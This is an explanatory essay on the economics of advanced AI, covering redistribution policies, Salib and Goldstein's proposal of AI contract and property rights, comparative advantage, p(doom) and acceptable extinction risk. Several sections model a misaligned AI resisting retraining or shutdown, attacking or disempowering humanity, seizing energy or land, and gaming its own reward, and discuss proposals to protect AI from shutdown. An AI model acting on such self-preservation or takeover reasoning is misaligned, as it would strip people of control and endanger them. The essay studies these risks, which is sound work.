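| Policy | Long-run effect on income inequality | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Universal basic capital | Lower | Fails if people can sell their shares |
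| Tax on capital, including computers and robots | Lower | Owners can move capital abroad |
| Permits to build computers and robots | Lower | Needs close monitoring of factories |
| Tax on energy or land | Somewhat lower | Natural resources earn a small share of income |
| Tax on consumption | Somewhat lower | Misses income that owners reinvest |
| Tax on AI services | None | The income it taxes dwindles |

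A tax on AI services, such as the token tax that Irwin and colleagues propose, could work well at first. Ownership of AI is even more concentrated than ownership of machines, so the tax might reduce inequality more than a tax on capital would. The tax would become less useful as AI software's share of income shrinks, unless a monopolist kept its prices high.

A tax on capital, which Trammell and Patel favour, can give people the same incomes as universal basic capital. But under the tax, a small group still owns the machines and has a reason to hide assets and to lobby for payments that grow more slowly than profits. Under universal basic capital, people own shares that grow automatically with the capital stock. Larsen and colleagues at the AI Futures Project propose that governments cap the number of robots and computers and auction permits to build them. Because firms pay before they build,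 the permits are harder to evade than a tax on capital.

All of this assumes that people avoid an AI takeover, as Growiec and colleagues state. Their summary of results has no entries for the dual economy, where people run out of things to redistribute among themselves. In the ten-person example, equal sharing would give each person 100 if people owned everything, 25 if AI systems owned 90% of the capital and 16 if they owned 99%.

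A tax on the AI systems would do far more. When they own 99%, a 10% tax on their income would raise 984, over six times everything people receive. The tax would have to be on income or capital, because a tax on human consumption fails once AI absorbs large amounts of output for its own purposes, according to a finding by Korinek and Lockwood that Growiec and colleagues cite. But a government can collect a tax from AI systems only if they have some reason to pay.

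### Giving AI systems a reason to keep the peace

In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026), law professor Peter Salib and philosopher Simon Goldstein look for such a reason in private law. They consider AI systems that have goals that conflict with people's, can plan strategically, and are powerful enough that either side could win a fight between them and humanity.

Today an AI system is the property of the company that made it. If its goals only partly match what the company wants, the company will replace or retrain it, with the law's backing. That would stop the system from pursuing its goals, so it has a reason to resist. Salib and Goldstein model this as a game in which each side can attack the other or leave it alone. For people, attacking means shutting the AI down, retraining it or controlling it completely. For the AI, it means permanently disempowering humanity. Each cell of the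 payoff table lists people's payoff first.

| | AI attacks | AI leaves people alone |
|---|---|---|
| People attack | 1,000 and 1,000 | 5,000 and 0 |
| People leave AI alone | 0 and 5,000 | 3,000 and 3,000 |

Attacking gives each side more whatever the other does, so both attack and get 1,000 each, when they could have had 3,000 each if neither attacked. This is a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player's best choice leaves both worse off. Salib and Goldstein chose the numbers for illustration, and only the ranking of the payoffs matters here.

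Threatening the AI with punishment would not help, because it already expects the worst. Protecting it from deletion might help, but not reliably. Suppose the law forbids deletion but lets companies keep the AI working for them. The AI will obey only if it gets more than 1,000 by doing so, and people will prefer this arrangement to leaving the AI alone only if they keep more than 3,000. With 5,000 to divide, a split of 1,500 for the AI and 3,500 for people satisfies both. If a one-sided attack were worth only 3,999, there would be too little to divide to satisfy both. People could also remove the protection later, and since keeping it requires them to give something up, the AI has grounds to expect that they will.

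Salib and Goldstein propose giving AI systems the right to make contracts instead, a right companies already have. A contract not to attack would be worthless, since no court would be left to enforce it after a successful attack. But courts could enforce small deals, such as trading computing time for a vaccine. In the model, each deal is worth 3 to each side, so after 1,667 deals each side has 5,001, more than a successful attack would bring.

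AI systems would also need the right to own property, so that nobody could confiscate what they earned, and the right to sue people who harmed them. Salib and Goldstein don't think AI needs the right to vote. They advise against giving an AI the right to copy itself, improve its own abilities or keep its activities private, because each could make it more dangerous or harder to predict.

### How much trade it takes to prevent an attack

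Contract rights make mutual trade a stable outcome, but mutual attack remains stable too, because each side trades if it expects trade and attacks if it expects an attack. The more deals lie ahead, the more likely an attack must seem before attacking becomes the better choice. With 1,667 deals ahead, trading scores only one point more than a successful attack, so a 0.1% chance that the other side will attack at once makes it better to attack. With 10,000 deals ahead, trading remains better until that chance exceeds 96%.

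Salib and Goldstein therefore want to grant the rights early, while AI systems are still too weak to threaten anyone. People could exploit such systems instead of paying them, which makes choosing to pay a costly and so believable sign of good intentions.

The count of 1,667 deals gives a deal in the distant future the same value as one today. Salib and Goldstein write that discounting the future would generally just mean more deals were needed. With their numbers, this is true only for very patient players. If each successive deal is worth 0.06% less than the one before, an endless series of deals adds up to exactly 5,000, the value of a successful attack. At any higher rate, no number of deals is worth as much as the attack. With one deal a day, peace is worth more than an attack at discount rates of up to almost 20% a year, but with one deal a week the limit is about 3%. The discount would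 have to include the chance that trade ends for some other reason, such as a company replacing the AI with a newer model.

A more patient AI is not always more peaceful, either. *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026) models a misaligned AI that may be shut down. A far-sighted AI gains from confrontation because it would secure its future, while a short-sighted one does not think the fight is worth the immediate losses. In Salib and Goldstein's game, the impatient AI attacks, because an attack brings an immediate prize but ends the trade. A far-sighted AI would therefore be safe to trade with only if it believed that its rights would last.

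The balance of power affects how AIs and people share the gains from peace. Salib and Goldstein imagine a war that destroys 20% of all resources and that each side has a 50% chance of winning. Each expects 40% of the resources from fighting, so both prefer any deal that gives them more than that. If the AI's chance of winning rises to 90%, fighting is worth 72% to the AI and 8% to people. A peaceful deal is still possible, but people can expect only between 8% and 28% from it. Peace could last while people's share shrank, much as in the dual economy.

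If the AI became so strong that it would lose nothing by going to war, the reason for peace would disappear. Property rights could help it become that strong, since it could buy computers, weapons or influence. Salib and Goldstein would attach duties to the rights, including bans on improving itself without human oversight and on investing in weapons or politics. The penalties would reflect how much a breach helped the AI escape control, even if it had harmed no one yet. They also suggest an emergency system that could cripple the production of advanced AI chips, which would harm AI far more than people.

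They conclude that the rights would reduce the overall risk, because a capable misaligned AI would almost certainly attack without them. That prediction comes from the payoffs they chose. If companies could control such systems without the rights, granting the rights would add to the risk.

To support the link between trade and peace, Salib and Goldstein cite a review of research on international conflict, which found about twice as many studies linking trade to peace as studies finding the opposite. They also cite an experiment in which Israelis who had the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian shares became more likely to vote for peace. All this evidence concerns people, who could not replace their trading partners with copies of themselves.

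### Trading with someone who is better at everything

Trade keeps the peace between AI systems and people only while people have something to sell. They could sell land and other resources, but once AI systems had bought what they wanted, people would have only their labour left to sell. Salib and Goldstein expect AI to eventually become better than people at every task. They argue that trade could continue even then because of comparative advantage. A surgeon who types faster than her secretary still gains by hiring him, since it gives her more time for surgery.

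An AI can copy itself, so its time isn't scarce in the way the surgeon's is. Salib and Goldstein accept this but point to other things that are scarce, such as computer chips. They imagine an AI whose only goal is to find prime numbers. Maintaining its own servers would take chip time away from finding primes. People don't need chips to live, so the AI might hire them to do the maintenance and pay them with something it can make with few resources, such as a vaccine formula.

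Suppose an AI uses its chips to find primes, and an hour of chip time is worth 100 to it. A repair takes either one hour of chip time to steer a robot or ten hours of human work, so the AI gains by hiring a person at any wage below 10 an hour. If the AI finds primes twice as fast, its chip time is worth 200 an hour, and the highest wage it would pay doubles to 20. A more capable AI can therefore be willing to pay more for human work.

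If the AI can add chip time at a cost of 2 an hour, it no longer has to give up any primes to make the repair, so it will pay at most 0.20 an hour. Kulveit's argument about very low wages relies on this point, which also appears in a reply to the forum post *AI alignment through comparative advantage*. Salib and Goldstein's case is strongest while chips are hard to make, and AI systems would have a strong incentive to make more of them.

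Pay can fall well before people become useless. *Organizing Intelligence* (2026) simulates firms that can use AI with roughly the competence and coordination ability of an average person. In one of its two markets, all fourteen people keep their jobs, but the specialists' wage falls by 30% and the coordinators' wage by 46%, because AI expands output and so lowers the price of what the firms sell. People remain worth hiring only if their wages reflect their productivity relative to AI and the cost of computing, and they will accept those wages only if they have no better option elsewhere.

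Comparative advantage therefore leaves open how many jobs there will be, what they will pay and who will receive the gains. The essay *Why I'm Worried About Job Loss + Thoughts on Comparative Advantage* makes this point in reply to the writer David Oks, who had argued that ordinary people need not worry. One commenter answered that the goods people want would probably get cheaper too, so the outcome depends on whether their prices fall faster than wages. This is a fair answer for goods that machines can make in quantity, but not for land.

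Catalini and colleagues add that people keep an advantage in fewer and fewer kinds of work as AI learns to simulate the physical world.

### When people's land is worth more than their work

Salib and Goldstein also describe a case in which comparative advantage fails completely. If energy is the AI's scarce input, people compete with it for that energy, and the AI needs less of it to do a job than a person needs to stay alive and do the same job. The AI would then do better to seize the world's power supply and, in their words, "let humans starve in the dark". They hope that powerful AI would remove this danger by inventing better energy sources, such as working fusion reactors, after which chips would again be its scarce input.

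Suppose the land that feeds one person could instead house AI services worth 50 a day, and the AI would pay up to 20 a day for that person's work. As long as the AI respects property rights, someone who owns land can rent it out for up to 50 and live well. Someone with only a wage of 20 cannot afford food grown on land that rents for 50. If the AI could seize the land at a cost of less than 30 a day, it would gain more than the person's work is worth to it.

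A participant in the forum discussion *Comparative advantage and AI* observes that the theory of comparative advantage shows two parties do at least as well by trading as by leaving each other alone, but does not compare trading with killing the other party and taking what they own. One participant thought European colonists had not traded much with Native Americans, and another called that wildly mistaken. If they did trade a lot, the history is more worrying, because the trade did not stop the colonists from taking the land.

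A misaligned AI may also gain by limiting how much it steals. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) models a misaligned AI that is stronger than people and chooses between trading with them and stealing from them. If several such AIs compete, people can move to the one that steals least. If there is only one, people can threaten to produce no more than they need to survive. If they make 10 units a year and need 4, an AI that takes the whole surplus of 6 gives them no reason to produce it again. It does better by taking part of the surplus every year, which would be something like a heavy tax. The threat works only if the AI wants what people make and cannot make it with fewer resources itself, and trade depends on the same condition.

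### Who would own the AI that trades?

In a discussion of Salib and Goldstein's proposal, *AI rights for human safety*, a reader asked whether capable AI systems with property rights would soon own everything. A reply on their behalf said that this depended on whether people kept an absolute or comparative advantage in making some goods. Such an advantage would keep people trading, but it would not stop the AI systems' share from growing, because they could save more, work faster and reinvest everything, as they do in the dual economy. Growiec and colleagues think that granting AI systems legal personhood is one way that economy could begin. Salib and Goldstein's proposal for reducing the risk of war could therefore raise ζ.

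They accept that outcome more readily because they care most about survival and because they think trade with AI could make people immensely wealthy in absolute terms. They also doubt that governments would tax AI systems out of existence. Foreign companies and immigrants cannot vote, yet few governments tax them so heavily that their rights become worthless, since that would destroy the gains from dealing with them. The same restraint would limit how much of the AI systems' income a government could pass on to people.

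*Against Coercion* (2026) goes further and proposes giving AI systems permanent legal ownership of their own weights (the numbers, set by training, that make up the model) and of the computers they need to exist. An AI that was safe from shutdown would have less reason to take over, and AI systems would help people stop any AI that tried, because it would threaten them too. Mowshowitz's reply to Assadi also applies here, since AI systems could protect one another and still take what belongs to people. Permanent ownership would also rule out shutting down an AI that turned out to be dangerous.

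In *How to Count AIs*, Goldstein, Salib and the law professor Yonathan Arbel have since proposed the "A-corp", a company run by AI systems and owned by identifiable people. It could hold property, make contracts and face lawsuits in its own name. Formally, ζ would stay at zero, because the profits would belong to human shareholders. But Goldstein, Salib and Arbel expect an A-corp's goals to match those of its AI managers, and they want this because a company with stable goals responds predictably to fines and lawsuits. The managers would also decide how much of the profit to pay out, and shareholders might find it hard to tell a sound investment from spending that served only the managers' goals.

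## When AI takes over: growth, extinction risk and the role of human work

Trade can keep AI systems and people at peace only while both would lose by fighting. In *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025; published in *Economic Modelling* in 2026), Growiec and Prettner study what follows if AI takes over. Researchers use p(doom) as shorthand for the probability that AI leads to human extinction or permanent disempowerment. Growiec and Prettner argue that explosive economic growth would require a takeover, and they calculate how much extinction risk that growth would be worth.

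### Human decisions as a bottleneck

Producing anything takes physical action and a set of instructions. Growiec and Prettner call these hardware (X) and software (S) and write output as

Y = F(X, S), where X = K + L and S = H + Ψ.

K is physical capital, including computers and robots, and L is human physical work. H is human cognitive work, and Ψ (psi) is digital software, including AI. Hardware and software are complements.

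As in the policy survey by Growiec and colleagues, human work is the bottleneck until AI can do every cognitive task, because investors can keep adding computers per person but each person has only one brain. The sum H + Ψ applies only once AI can do every cognitive task.

Suppose hardware and software both start at 100, output is also 100, and the elasticity of substitution is 0.5. If only hardware grows a hundredfold, output rises to just 198. If both grow a hundredfold, output rises to 10,000. Growiec and Prettner therefore expect an economy that still needs human thought to grow at about its historical rate, 1.75% a year. A fully automated economy could grow as fast as it adds computing capacity, which they put at 20% to 30% a year. They assume energy supplies keep up.

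Growiec (2026), in *The Economics of Transformative AI*, traces how the scarce input, which earns most of the income, has changed over two centuries. Before industrialisation, it was physical labour. Machines then replaced muscle, and income shifted first to machine owners and later to the skilled people whose thinking the machines required. AI replaces thinking in the same way, and Growiec too expects the labour share to fall towards zero once AI can do every task.

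Running a company, governing a country and commanding an army are also cognitive tasks. Suppose a factory takes 100 days to build, including 10 spent waiting for managers and officials to make decisions. If AI does everything else a hundred times faster, the factory takes about 11 days, and even better AI can't bring that below 10 while people still make the decisions. If AI also makes the decisions a hundred times faster, the factory takes one day. In this framework, the bottleneck that holds back growth also keeps human work valuable. Letting AI make the decisions removes it, which brings explosive growth, ends the scarcity that supports wages, and leaves AI in charge.

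Growiec and Prettner expect competition to remove human oversight, because a firm or army that waits for human approval is slower than a rival that does not. People gradually lose influence in the same way in Kulveit and colleagues' account. AI systems may also seize control, because having more resources and being impossible to switch off would help a system achieve almost any goal. Growiec and Prettner assume that one system would end up in charge and that people could not reverse the takeover.

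### The formula for p(doom)

They break the future down into four uncertain steps:

- p₁ is the probability that transformative AI arrives within some chosen period.
- p₂ is the probability that it takes over, if it arrives.
- p₃ is the probability that its goals conflict with human flourishing at that point, if it takes over.
- p₄ is the probability that it is not corrigible, if its goals are good at first.

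A corrigible AI, in this paper, corrects its own goals when new information shows that they were flawed, and keeps them intact when it upgrades itself. (Safety researchers more often use the word for an AI that lets people correct it, but after a takeover people no longer can.) The formula is

p(doom) = p₁p₂p₃ + p₁p₂(1 − p₃)p₄.

The first term covers an AI that is misaligned from the start, and the second covers one that goes wrong later. Growiec and Prettner give no values for the four probabilities, so the ones here are only illustrative: p₁ = 0.8, p₂ = 0.5, and p₃ = p₄ = 0.3.

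| Outcome | Formula | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| No transformative AI | 1 − p₁ | 20% |
| Transformative AI, people stay in charge | p₁(1 − p₂) | 40% |
| AI takes over and remains aligned | p₁p₂(1 − p₃)(1 − p₄) | 19.6% |
| AI takes over and is misaligned from the start | p₁p₂p₃ | 12% |
| AI takes over and goes wrong later | p₁p₂(1 − p₃)p₄ | 8.4% |

The last two rows add up to a p(doom) of 20.4%. Halving the probability of a takeover would halve this to 10.2%. Halving the probability of initial misalignment would cut it only to 16.2%, because systems that start out aligned can still go wrong later.

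In the third row, which Growiec and Prettner call "cornucopia", a benevolent AI runs an economy of enormous wealth, but here too people have permanently lost control. Anyone who counts the loss of control itself as disempowerment, as Kulveit and colleagues do, would put p(doom) at 40% in this example. The formula also leaves out accidents and deliberate misuse, which could be catastrophic without any takeover, so Growiec and Prettner regard the total risk from AI as higher.

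### Five ways a takeover could end badly

The paper describes five failure modes:

1. The AI does not care about people. It spends energy and materials on something else, such as making paperclips, and leaves people without what they need to live.
2. Its idea of human welfare is too narrow. It provides most of what people consume but leaves out something essential, such as fresh water or oxygen.
3. Its idea of human welfare is too wide. It counts something deadly as a benefit, for example a new drug that is both blissful and lethal.
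4. The side effects of growth build up. Pollution, the risk of war or a loss of purpose gets worse as the economy grows, and the AI fixed its goals before anyone understood the danger.
5. The AI stops working. It might alter itself to collect its reward without doing anything, leaving people dependent on machines that they cannot operate.

The fourth resembles a danger that economists have modelled assuming people are in charge. Leopold Aschenbrenner and Philip Trammell found that a society that notices a growing threat to its survival may spend more and more of its income on safety, so that the risk rises and then falls. An AI with fixed goals would not increase its safety spending in this way.

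### How much risk would be worth taking?

To judge whether the gamble is worthwhile, Growiec and Prettner imagine a social planner, a decision-maker who wants the best for everyone. The planner can keep people in charge and accept growth of 1.75% a year forever. Or the planner can allow a takeover, which kills everyone immediately with probability p and otherwise brings much faster growth. If W₀ is total well-being without the takeover and W_A is total well-being after a successful one, the planner accepts the gamble as long as p is below

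1 − W₀ ÷ W_A.

Well-being in any year depends on consumption, c, through a utility function:

u(c) = (c^(1 − θ) − 1) ÷ (1 − θ).

The parameter θ (theta) measures risk aversion. If θ is 1, the formula becomes the logarithm of c, and each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of utility. If θ is 2, the formula becomes 1 − 1/c, which never exceeds 1.

With 30% growth after the takeover and a planner who discounts future well-being by 3% a year, the highest extinction risk the planner would accept is about 45% under logarithmic utility. With θ = 2 it is about one in 87,000, which the paper rounds to one in 100,000. The planner would accept certain extinction in exchange for the growth if extinction came at least 42 years after the takeover under logarithmic utility, or at least 379 years after it with θ = 2. Growiec repeated the θ = 2 results in February 2026.

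Part of the gap comes from the upper limit on utility. With logarithmic utility, exponential growth adds to well-being forever, and a large enough gain can justify almost any risk. With bounded utility, even infinite consumption adds only a finite amount, and people already well off are close to the maximum.

How close people today are to the highest possible utility depends on the assumed level of consumption at which utility is zero. Here that level is 1, and the paper's results imply a starting consumption of about 47,000, roughly what a person in a rich country spends in dollars in a year. With θ = 2, people today therefore already have 99.998% of the highest possible utility. Unlimited wealth could add only the remaining 0.002%, so hardly any risk is worth taking for it.

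In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Charles Jones (2023) bases the scale of utility on what people pay to reduce their risk of dying. An extra year of life is worth around $250,000 to an average American, about six times a year's consumption. If θ is 2, this puts utility today at 6 on a scale with a maximum of 7. That leaves much more room for improvement than Growiec and Prettner's numbers, which imply that a year of life is worth about 47,000 times a year's consumption, or over $2 billion. Putting Jones's figure into their calculation, with growth and discounting unchanged, gives very different limits.

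| Highest acceptable risk of extinction | Logarithmic utility | θ = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Growiec and Prettner | 45% | 0.001% |
| Same calculation with Jones's value of a year of life | 59% | 7.8% |

Bounded utility still makes the planner far more cautious, but most of the difference between 45% and one in 100,000 comes from the starting point of the scale.

Growiec and Prettner write that, with θ = 2, the planner would accept a 30% risk of extinction at the takeover and a further 30% risk later, as long as the later extinction came at least 1,785 years afterwards. This cannot be right. A 30% immediate risk is already thousands of times higher than their own limit, so no delay of the later risk could make the two acceptable together. The figure is probably a numerical error.

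### Longer lives change the calculation

Jones also asks how long people should keep using a dangerous AI. In his first model, each year of use raises consumption by 10% and carries a 1% risk of extinction. People should stop when a year of life becomes worth ten times a year's consumption (10% ÷ 1%). With logarithmic utility, they reach that point after 40 years, when consumption has grown 55-fold and the total risk has reached 33%. With θ = 2, they reach it after four and a half years, when consumption has risen by 57% and the total risk is 4%. If the annual risk is 2%, people should stop at once in both cases, because a year of life is already worth more than five times a year's consumption.

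In Jones's second model, the only extinction risk comes when people adopt the AI. If growth then rises from 2% to 10% a year, the highest acceptable risk is about 35% with nearly logarithmic utility, 4.9% with risk aversion (θ) of 2 and 1.9% with θ = 3. A blog post on the model, Splitting Infinity's *Modifying Jones' "AI Dilemma" Model*, puts people's measured risk aversion at around 1.5, which gives a limit of about 10%.

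The limits rise steeply if AI also helps people live longer. If it halves the death rate, the limit goes from 4.9% to 29% with θ = 2, and from 1.9% to 26.5% with θ = 3. Extra years of life don't lose value the way extra consumption does, and an individual's risks of dying from cancer and from AI add together. Under this reasoning, a 10% chance that everyone dies is no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population. Jones notes that many people would disagree, and their limits would be lower.

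### What the experts' probabilities can settle

Published estimates of p(doom) in Growiec's 2026 list range from about 0% (Yann LeCun) through 20% (Yoshua Bengio) and 50% (Geoffrey Hinton) to nearly 100% (Eliezer Yudkowsky). The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI have given figures between 10% and 25%. Jones cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers in which the median estimate was 5% or 10%, depending on the wording of the question.

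These figures measure slightly different things and are hard to compare with the planner's limits. The planner needs to know the risk of doom if AI takes over, but most people who state a p(doom) give the overall probability, which also allows for the chance that no takeover happens. In the worked example, p(doom) is about 20%, but the risk of doom after a takeover is 51%.

Under Growiec and Prettner's limit for θ = 2, the dispute over extinction risk hardly matters, since every estimate except those very near zero is far above the limit. It matters a great deal under Jones's limits of 2% to 10%, which fall in the middle of the range that researchers consider plausible. More evidence may not settle it soon. *Why They Disagree* (2025), which breaks public arguments about AI down into their premises, rates the dispute over jobs as the most resolvable of the three it examines, because researchers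 can measure displacement and partly wait to see what happens. Waiting is of little use for extinction risk, because the evidence would come too late to act on.

### How much to spend on safety

Growiec and Prettner also find that, even with logarithmic utility, the planner would give up 87.5% of consumption every year, forever, to avoid a 10% chance of extinction at the takeover. But consumption grows by 30% a year, so someone who lost 87.5% of it would be back at the old level after about seven years. The figure reflects how much the future is worth in the model and is not a budget for today.

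Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, assumes that people will develop AI and calculates how much to spend now on reducing its existential risk. American agencies value a life at about $10 million when setting safety rules. On that basis, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than a year's GDP per head. Jones then allows for the possibility that spending is not very effective. In his baseline, the risk is 1% over the next ten years, spending can remove at most half of it, and spending a year's GDP would remove a quarter of it. The best level of spending is 15.8% of GDP a year for the decade, which reduces the risk from 1% to 0.67%.

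Jones varied these numbers in 10 million simulations. Optimal spending averaged 8.1% of GDP and was at least 1% in about two thirds of the simulations. In the other third it was usually zero, because the risk was small and spending did little to reduce it. With the baseline's other values, a risk of 0.1% would be too small to justify any spending. These results count only the lives of people now alive. Giving some weight to a future generation as large as today's would raise optimal spending in the baseline to 29.5% of GDP.

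Doubling the risk also raises optimal spending in Jones's model, from 15.8% to 23.2%. Growiec and Prettner have argued elsewhere for the opposite effect, a paradox of doom in which a greater threat weakens the incentive to prevent it, because people care less about the distant future if they think humanity may not survive. The risk of their own death has less effect because they can still care about their children's lives.

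For example, suppose people discount the future by 1% a year and face an annual extinction risk of m. A steady well-being of 1 a year is then worth 1 ÷ (0.01 + m) in total. Cutting the annual risk from 1% to 0.9% raises this value from 50 to 52.6. Cutting the risk from 5% to 4.9% raises the value only from 16.7 to 16.9, about a tenth as much.

The two results differ because the danger comes once in Jones's model, so those who survive it have a safe future worth protecting. In the simple sum, the danger returns every year, so people who avert a little of it still expect to die from the rest.

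Governments may spend too little on safety even if their citizens want it. In the Australian Treasury lecture *The economics of human extinction* (2026), the economist and politician Andrew Leigh argues that a country which reduces the risk pays the whole cost while every country benefits, so each can hope that others will act. Future generations benefit too, but they cannot vote or pay. Companies profit from more capable AI, but part of the value of their safety work goes to their rivals.

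### Adopting AI slowly

So far, the planner has made a single choice between a takeover and no takeover. In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) model a society that can adopt a new technology one industry at a time and learn about its dangers along the way. The technology improves faster than the old one but may turn out to be harmful. If it does, some of the industries already using it cannot switch back. The harm grows with the technology's power, and the paper lists mass unemployment as one possible form of it.

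In their example there is a 20% chance that the technology is harmful, and if it is, the harm takes 20 years on average to appear. The probability that it is harmful therefore falls with each year that passes without a disaster, to about 8% after 20 years and about 3% after 40. Industries where a disaster would do the least damage should adopt first. Adoption across all industries should take about 40 years if the technology raises annual growth from 2% to 2.6%, and almost 60 if it raises growth to 3.8%.

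Faster growth is a reason for more caution here because the possible damage also grows faster, and because a short delay removes little of the total value of a technology that will be enormously valuable for a very long time. Firms adopt too early because they pay for only part of the damage. Acemoglu and Lensman suggest taxing use of the technology, or banning it in the most dangerous industries until the risk is low enough. Caution can also have drawbacks. Gans (2024) cites a study in which patenting on medical implants fell by 35% after a possible extension of manufacturers' legal liability.

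The model works only for growth below the discount rate (4% in the example), so it cannot handle growth of 30% a year. It also applies only if the danger becomes visible while most of the economy can still switch back. Growiec and Prettner think that alignment has to succeed at the first critical attempt, since an AI in charge would not let people reprogram it. If they are right, years without trouble before a takeover would be weak evidence about what happens afterwards.

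### Whose welfare is in the sum?

Growiec and Prettner's calculations represent everyone's consumption with a single figure. Their framework implies that wages lose almost all their importance after the takeover, but the planner considers only average consumption, which grows by 30% a year. A person with no capital might get none of that growth.

Growiec and Prettner discuss distribution elsewhere, when they ask what an aligned AI should maximise. Suppose it can give two people 10 and 90, or 40 each. An AI that maximises total consumption would choose the first, and one that maximises the consumption of the worst-off person would choose the second. Both are aligned with some respectable view of human welfare. Growiec and Prettner's formula covers both cases with a parameter for aversion to inequality, and they conclude that many people could fare badly even under an aligned AI. But their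 risk limits don't use that parameter.

Jones's second model can show what the average hides. He observes that poor people should be willing to take larger gambles than rich ones, because extra consumption is worth more to them. Applying his formula to individuals, with θ = 2 and 2% growth without AI, gives these limits on the extinction risk each person should accept:

| Starting consumption | Own consumption grows 10% a year with AI | Grows 4% a year | Grows 2% a year, as without AI |
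|---|---|---|---|
| Half the average | 10% | 5.3% | 0% |
| Average | 4.9% | 2.5% | 0% |
| Twice the average | 2.4% | 1.2% | 0% |

Poorer people should accept more extinction risk from AI only if they share in the gains, and people who gain nothing should accept none. If AI took the job of someone with average consumption, and their living standard halved and then grew by 2% a year, the change would be as bad for them as a 7.7% chance of immediate extinction, even if the AI were perfectly safe. People who lose their wages should therefore accept less risk than owners of capital, unless somebody compensates them. If a government guaranteed everyone a share of the growth, its citizens would have reason to accept more risk.

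Growiec and Prettner point out that a few heads of AI companies could take the gamble for everyone, and that their careers suggest they are less risk-averse than most people. Jones (2025) raises the same possibility about entrepreneurs in his slides. The heads of AI companies also own shares in them, so for both reasons they would accept a higher extinction risk than their customers would.

*Hedging the Singularity* (2026) models both the risk of extinction from AI and the distribution of its gains. It separates ordinary households, which can buy shares in listed companies, from AI owners, who also hold stakes that the public cannot buy. A sudden leap in AI may wipe everyone out. If it does not, total consumption jumps, but households receive a smaller share of it. For example, if consumption rises from 100 to 1,000 while the households' share falls from 90% to 5%, surviving households have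 50 instead of 90. Buying listed AI shares protects them only in part, since much of the gain goes to private stakes.

### Fast growth with people in charge

The trade-off assumes that people must give up control to get explosive growth. Other models produce fast growth without a takeover. GDP grows by 15.4% in the last year of Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario for 2030, and by 18% a year after full automation in Korinek and Suh's simulation. Humans are the owners in both. But neither model includes decisions that wait for human approval, so neither tests whether people could stay in charge while the economy grew that fast.

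If growth with people in charge were 10% a year instead of 1.75%, the case for a takeover would be much weaker, because the planner would have less to gain from the gamble. Growiec and Prettner's limit would fall from 45% to 32% with logarithmic utility, and from 7.8% to 2% with θ = 2 and Jones's value of a year of life.

People might also keep control without approving every decision, as a board of directors does through its power to dismiss a company's manager. Suppose AI ran an economy growing by 30% a year, and a human authority could halt any project. If its reviews held up 1% of output at any moment, the economy would still grow by 30% a year but would be 1% smaller than it could have been, a delay of 12 days. Human decisions limit growth in the long run only if the economy needs more of them as it grows.

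Growiec and Prettner would answer that even small delays are a disadvantage under competition, especially in war, where an army that waits for human approval may lose to one that does not. A veto also has to be informed. At 30% growth, the economy would be about a thousand times larger after 23 years. If the number of projects grew in proportion and people reviewed only as many as before, they would see a thousandth of the former share. AI systems could choose which projects people review, but then control would depend on those systems being aligned.

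A human veto over AI would do little for wages if it needed only a few reviewers, because people could keep control of AI while most of them had no paid work. If vetoes did slow the economy down, the high pay would go to the few officials and managers who held them.
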